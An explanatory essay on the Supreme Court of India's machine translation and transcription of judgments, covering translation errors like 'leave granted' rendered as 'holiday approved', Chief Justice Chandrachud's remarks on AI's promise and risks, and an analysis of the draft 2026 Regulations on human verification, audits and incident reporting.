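On 12 August 2024, Justices B. R. Gavai and K. V. Viswanathan delivered a judgment in a case with faulty English translations of Hindi court records, according to LawChakra's *‘Leave Granted’ Becomes ‘Chutti Sweekaar’*. Viswanathan then told the lawyers that he had once used AI to translate a judgment, and it had translated "leave granted" as *chhutti sweekaar*, "holiday approved". Gavai added that the phrase sometimes became *avkaash sweekrit*, "vacation approved", according to *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*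 (Dhumale, 2024).

Viswanathan told the story again at an arbitration event in Gujarat in September 2026. The judgment was his first after joining the Supreme Court in May 2023, and he had been curious how it would read in Hindi. This time he gave the phrase as *chutti swikriti*, according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026).

Neither account names the software. Viswanathan said in 2024 that "I was using AI", which suggests that he ran the translation himself, perhaps with a public tool, so his story is weak evidence about SUVAS. Chandrachud's account is more relevant because he was describing the Court's own translations. He said that the machine rendered "leave granted" as "avakash prapt hogya", roughly "holiday obtained", and that somebody had to correct it. He told much the same story in LatestLY's *Supreme Court translates 37000 judgements since 1947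 in Hindi*, again without naming SUVAS. The Court's system probably did make this mistake in drafts, but there is no sign that it survived vetting and reached e-SCR.

The software chooses the everyday meaning because "leave" usually means time off. Employers also "grant" that kind of leave, so the second word makes the wrong reading more likely. "Leave granted" is often a complete sentence at the very start of a judgment, so software that translates one sentence at a time has no other context to use. The correct Hindi would use *anumati*, "permission".

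A litigant reading the mistranslation would read that someone's holiday had been approved and might miss that the Court had admitted the appeal. In a full judgment the harm is small, because the result comes at the end and the opening is obviously nonsense. The error would be more serious in a short order that did little except grant leave, and the Registry originally planned to translate daily orders too.

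One way to fix the error is for an administrator to add "leave granted" and its legal translation to Anuvaad's glossary for everyone in the organisation to use. The entry has to cover the whole phrase, because "leave" on its own sometimes means time off. In Rajasthan High Court's *भारतीय बैंक एवं अन्य का प्रबन्धन बनाम जी. रामचन्द्रन एवं अन्य* (2007), a Hindi version of a Supreme Court judgment on bank pensions, *chhutti* is correct because the employees had taken unpaid leave. A glossary that changed every "leave" to "permission" would have made that translation wrong.

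The same translation appears to contain another error of this type. Law reports use "Held" to introduce what a court decided, but the Hindi here seems to be *aayojit*, which refers to holding an event. The proper term, *abhinirdharit*, appears in the Hindi version of another Supreme Court judgment, from 2008, on the Rajasthan High Court's website. It is unclear whether software or a person chose *aayojit*, or whether anybody vetted the text. But a glossary could have prevented the mistake, and a vetter who compared the Hindi with the English should have caught it.

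Glossaries only help with fixed terms, and only after someone has noticed the error, so the vetter still has to read everything. Two Supreme Court judges made a similar point in October 2025 when they criticised the translation of a trial court judgment in a case unrelated to SUVAS. Daksha Legal's *In matters of law, words are of indispensable importance* (2025) quotes them as writing that in law "every comma has an impact".

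The Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025) reported that the Court's own list of challenges included translation accuracy and the need for people to verify the output. The Court also told the government that it had not assessed the impact of adopting AI. By March 2025, 14 High Courts were using AI to translate judgments.

### Legal prose in any language

An accurate translation may still be hard to understand. Three policy specialists argue in ThePrint's *Indian courts are using AI without accountability* that translating jargon-heavy judgments into regional languages will not by itself make them clearer, and point out that the Supreme Court has criticised judges for impenetrable prose. For example, *abhinirdharit* is the correct Hindi word for "held", but many Hindi speakers would never use it outside a court.

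The objection is strongest for litigants. A lawyer or judge in a Hindi-speaking district already knows the Hindi legal terms and may need the full reasoning, so a faithful translation is useful even if it is dense. Someone who has lost a pension case mainly needs to know what the Court decided, why, and what happens next.

On 14 September 2026 the Court announced Jan Soochna Seva ("public information service"), which meets some of this need. It offers summaries of selected judgments and orders in simple Hindi, with audio and video bulletins of about 15 to 30 minutes, according to Business Standard's *SC launches Hindi information service 'Jan Soochna Seva' on Hindi Diwas* (2026). The Court expects the recordings to help people who find long legal documents difficult, including people with disabilities, and plans to add other languages in stages. But the service covers only judgments the Court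 considers significant, so most people with an ordinary pension or land case will still have to work through the full translation or ask a lawyer to explain it.

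## Chandrachud's reasons and cautions, and the checks proposed since

### The argument for translation

In one week of January 2023, Chandrachud made most of his case for translating the Supreme Court's judgments, nearly all of which were then only in English. On 21 January he told a Bar Council event in Mumbai that the next step in the Court's mission was to provide its judgments in every Indian language. He asked what good a judgment was to a rural litigant who did not understand its language, according to The Hitavada. Supreme Court Observer quotes him as saying there that "the niceties of English will not help rural lawyers".

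Three days later, at the Delhi High Court, he extended the argument to the 99.9% of citizens who, he said, could not understand English, "particularly in its legal avatar". He said access to justice could not be meaningful unless people could read judgments in a language they understood (Thapliyal, 2023, *Supreme Court Judgments To Be Made Available In Four Regional Languages*).

Chandrachud does not seem to have given a source for his percentage. It would mean that only 1.4 million of India's roughly 1.4 billion people can follow a judgment in English, which may be fewer than the number of lawyers in the country. He presumably meant that even most of the one in ten Indians who listed English in the 2011 census cannot follow legal English. That is plausible, though legal Hindi has the same problem. His argument works just as well with the census figure, since nine in ten Indians did not list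 English at all.

Chandrachud planned to start with translations into Hindi, Tamil, Gujarati and Odia. On Republic Day, 26 January, he said the Court's mission was to cover all the "Scheduled Languages", the 22 listed in the Constitution's eighth schedule. In late April he told an audience in Delhi that more than 4,000 judgments were available in Hindi, and urged the Delhi High Court to translate its own judgments, Deccan Herald reported.

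Prime Minister Narendra Modi had welcomed the idea the day after the Mumbai speech. He expected it to help people, "particularly youngsters", according to narendramodi.in's *PM welcomes CJI's idea of making SC judgments available in regional languages* (2023). Chandrachud instead talked mainly about litigants and lawyers, and later about getting the judgments into district courts.

### The April 2024 address

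Chandrachud gave his fullest account of AI's risks on 13 April 2024, at a conference in New Delhi between the Supreme Courts of India and Singapore. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, gave the keynote, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore (2024), though some Indian outlets described Chandrachud's speech as the keynote. The Supreme Court of India's newsletter printed only three sentences of Chandrachud's speech, all about ties between the two countries, so accounts of the rest rely mainly on news reports.

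Chandrachud called AI the "next frontier of innovation", credited it with unmatched efficiency and accuracy in legal research, and expected it to speed up the courts. In the same speech he warned about a New York lawyer whose brief cited court decisions that AI had made up, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about accuracy. According to Business Standard's *AI in modern processes raises complex ethical, legal considerations*, he said that without "robust auditing mechanisms", such "hallucinations" could lead to bad advice and, in extreme cases, miscarriages of justice.

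Chandrachud described two judges who had consulted ChatGPT. In Colombia in 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla asked it whether an autistic child had to pay fees for therapy, and included the conversation in his judgment. A judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked it about bail in cases involving cruelty. Chandrachud stressed that the High Court had not used the answer to decide the merits (Saxena, 2024, *CJI DY Chandrachud Advocates for Ethical AI Integration in Legal Research*). He concluded that courts "cannot avoid the question" of using AI in deciding cases, but did not say how far they should go.

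His next concern was indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule or program puts one group at a disadvantage. Bawa (2024), in *Use Of AI In Court Adjudication Presents Both Opportunities & Challenges*, reports that Chandrachud's example was a European Court of Human Rights case about Czech ability tests that sent disproportionate numbers of Roma children to special schools. He said the problem could arise in AI from incomplete or inaccurate training data, or inside a "black box" whose workings even its developers cannot follow. He gave facial recognition as an example of high-risk AI because it is so intrusive.

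He also feared a two-tier system in which "the poor may find themselves relegated to inferior AI-driven assistance" while rich clients and large firms used better tools. But he thought technology could also weaken existing hierarchies. Streaming services had reduced the power of record labels, and video hearings now let lawyers argue before the Supreme Court without paying to travel to Delhi.

Several of these warnings fit the Court's own tools, although the news reports do not quote him applying them that way. If the transcription software handles some accents worse than others, lawyers from some regions will get worse transcripts, which is the kind of indirect discrimination he described. The Court could test for this by measuring the word error rate separately for speakers with different first languages. Translation also has a two-tier element, because people who read English get the authoritative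 judgment and everyone else gets a corrected machine draft, though most of them previously got nothing.

### "18 regional languages and Hindi"

The Court used live transcription to turn English speech into English text, and SUVAS to translate written judgments. One passage of the address describes them as a single system. Business Insider India, in a report from the news agency ANI, quotes Chandrachud as saying that "live transcription services translate judicial proceedings into 18 regional languages and Hindi", using SUVAS.

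Business Today's *AI in legal research is "game-changer"; offers unmatched efficiency, accuracy* (2024) ends the quotation before the reference to SUVAS, so the transcription service appears to do the translating by itself. ANI's longer version already wrongly presents SUVAS as part of live transcription, and so does Bawa's paraphrase for LiveLaw. The mistake was therefore probably in the speech, though both reporters could have worked from the same handout. A recording would show whether the speech contained it.

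The figure of "18 regional languages and Hindi" also looks wrong. In December 2024 the government told Parliament that translations existed in Hindi and 17 other languages, so the figure probably counts Hindi twice.

Chandrachud may have been thinking of a plan from the year before. In May 2023, during the same-sex marriage hearings, the senior advocate Rakesh Dwivedi pointed out that people who did not know English might not understand the live stream. According to Bar and Bench, Chandrachud replied that "we are working on making the transcript available in regional languages immediately". There is no sign that the Court published any translated transcripts, and the official translation figures cover only judgments.

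Translating transcripts would also make some errors harder to find. If the software had translated "constitutional Gods" into Hindi, a vetter comparing the Hindi with the English transcript would have found the translation accurate, even though the transcript itself had the wrong word.

### Human checks and human judgment

Chandrachud consistently said that people had to check the translations. In his Delhi speech of January 2023, he said that the machine translation must match what the judges had written. He wanted a committee of two judges in every High Court, one from the district judiciary, because most district judges had written judgments in the regional languages. Retired judicial officers would check the translations, "even sitting at home", and the Supreme Court would pay them. The Court largely followed this plan, but it also recruited advocates and trainees when it tried to translate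 36,000 judgments quickly.

In September 2024, seven weeks before he retired, Chandrachud told lawyers in court that people still reviewed the final translations, and gave the "leave granted" error as a reason. LatestLY reported that by then Tamil had the most translations after Hindi.

At the launch, Chandrachud told counsel that they could look at the transcripts while staff corrected them. He said less about checking after that, and at a conference in Chandigarh on 10 August 2024 he talked about how useful the transcripts were. He had used them while writing judgments, to follow the finer points of the arguments, and he expected later readers to learn from them what had influenced a decision. LawChakra's *AI can Augment but Can Never Replace Innovative Spark and Creative Intelligence* reports that he recalled a retired judge, A. P. Sen, telling him that a judge's written words last while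 a lawyer's arguments often fade.

He also said that transcription had improved the quality of the Court's jurisprudence and made judges more accountable, according to Bar and Bench's *Language a big barrier for people to engage with courts*. He was in a good position to know whether the transcripts helped him, but the broader claim is harder to establish because it would require comparing judgments written with and without them. Accuracy matters more if judges rely on the transcripts, because a judge writing months after a hearing may not remember that counsel said "not" if the transcript omits it.

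In the same speech, he welcomed AI for tasks that software can automate, but said it could "augment, but never replace" human creativity, emotional intelligence and judgment. Malik reports in *CJI Chandrachud stresses AI's role in augmenting, not replacing human insight* that Justice Surya Kant called for a balance between new technology and the human elements of judging. Chandrachud seems to have said little in public about either tool since he retired.

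### The Draft 2026 Regulations

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published its first draft rules on AI, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*. They would apply to every court in the country and to tribunals. The public had 17 days to comment.

The draft is not yet binding. It would take effect in the Supreme Court on a date that the Chief Justice announces in the official Gazette, and each High Court's Chief Justice would choose a date for the courts in that state. On 24 November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

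| Subject | Practice in Chandrachud's term | Draft 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Correction by TERES's transcribers; a link for the lawyers | Review and certification by a "Designated Officer" |
| Translations | Vetting by retired judicial officers, translators, advocates and trainees | Verification by a person |
| Telling people about AI | No mention of AI on the December 2023 transcript | Notice to the parties; a declaration by the Court |
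| Testing before use | A live trial in Court Room 1 | An impact assessment; a closed trial if the authorities want one |
| Audits | None published | At least once a year, in-house |
| Record of errors | None published | An incident database |

Regulation 19 would change transcription more than translation. It allows automated transcripts subject to "mandatory review and certification of accuracy by a Designated Officer". The officer must be a judicial officer or a member of the court's staff who is personally responsible for the system, so a company's own proofreaders would not qualify. Certification would return to the Court some of the work it tried to hand over in 2023, when the Registry told bidders not to depend on it.

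The review could be a lot of work, because replaying a four-and-a-half-hour hearing takes that long even before the officer stops to correct anything. The draft does not define "review", so an officer might instead read the text quickly and sign it. A quick read would catch an error like "Som 226", but probably not a missing "not".

For translations, regulation 19 requires "human verification of accuracy and fidelity to the original". The Court's vetters were already supposed to do this. The wording rules out checking only whether the Hindi reads well, but it does not set qualifications for the verifier or require a second reader.

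### Exceptions to the checks

Regulation 8(3) requires courts to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, with two exceptions. The responsible officer can waive verification for reasons recorded in writing. Output also counts as verified, without anyone checking it first, if the tool does only administrative work and the AI Secretariat certifies the tool as reliable. The Secretariat would be a new office at the Supreme Court and each High Court.

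The second exception could seriously weaken the rule for translations. The draft defines administrative work as everything except adjudication, meaning work that directly involves applying law to facts to decide people's rights. Translating a finished judgment for e-SCR decides nobody's rights, so it looks administrative. If the Secretariat certified SUVAS, the Court could argue that every translation already met the verification requirement in regulation 19. But the tool must do administrative work "exclusively", and SUVAS might fail that test if judges also used it to read evidence.

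Transcripts have better protection. Regulation 19 makes their certification "mandatory", and courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one. Transcription would also be harder to classify as purely administrative, because the draft treats hearing a case as adjudication, although it lists keeping records as administrative work.

The draft does not set an error rate or any other test for certifying a tool as reliable. It also does not limit the reasons an officer can give for skipping a check, or require the court to publish them. Under a deadline like the one in November 2023, a shortage of vetters might seem a good enough reason. The Chief Justice could also relax regulation 19, again for written reasons, as long as this did not violate the draft's general principles.

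Some flexibility may be justified, because not every standard notice that software fills in from a database needs checking, and an officer who relies on AI for a decision remains accountable and cannot blame a hallucination. But readers of a published translation cannot tell whether anyone checked it. The Court could fix this by excluding published transcripts and translations from both exceptions, or at least by labelling the unchecked ones.

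### Registers, audits and error reports

Each court would keep a register of its approved AI systems, with their purposes, suppliers, audits and recorded incidents. This could reveal who supplies the Supreme Court's transcription. But the draft makes publication subject to confidentiality, data protection and cyber security, so the public might see only part of the register.

Courts would audit their tools in-house at least once a year, and could not give source code or datasets to outsiders for an audit elsewhere. This protects sensitive data, but it also means that the courts would be assessing their own tools. Outsiders could still check the published transcripts and translations without the code.

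The incident database might miss many translation errors. The draft defines an incident as an event that causes harm, infringes a right, disrupts the court's work or breaches data security, or creates a substantial risk of doing so. Officers would also have to report errors "with potential legal consequences". Because only the English judgment has legal force, an officer could decide that a mistranslation into Hindi has no such consequences. The draft also does not require vetters to log the mistakes they correct, though a record of them would be the easiest way to learn how accurate SUVAS is.

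Tools already in use, which include live transcription and SUVAS, would get a review within a year of the rules taking effect. High Courts, tribunals and commissions would then have to publish annual transparency reports on their AI systems, audits and incidents. This requirement does not cover the Supreme Court. A new national body based there would publish a yearly report on AI in all Indian courts, but the draft does not specify how much that report must include about the Supreme Court's own tools.
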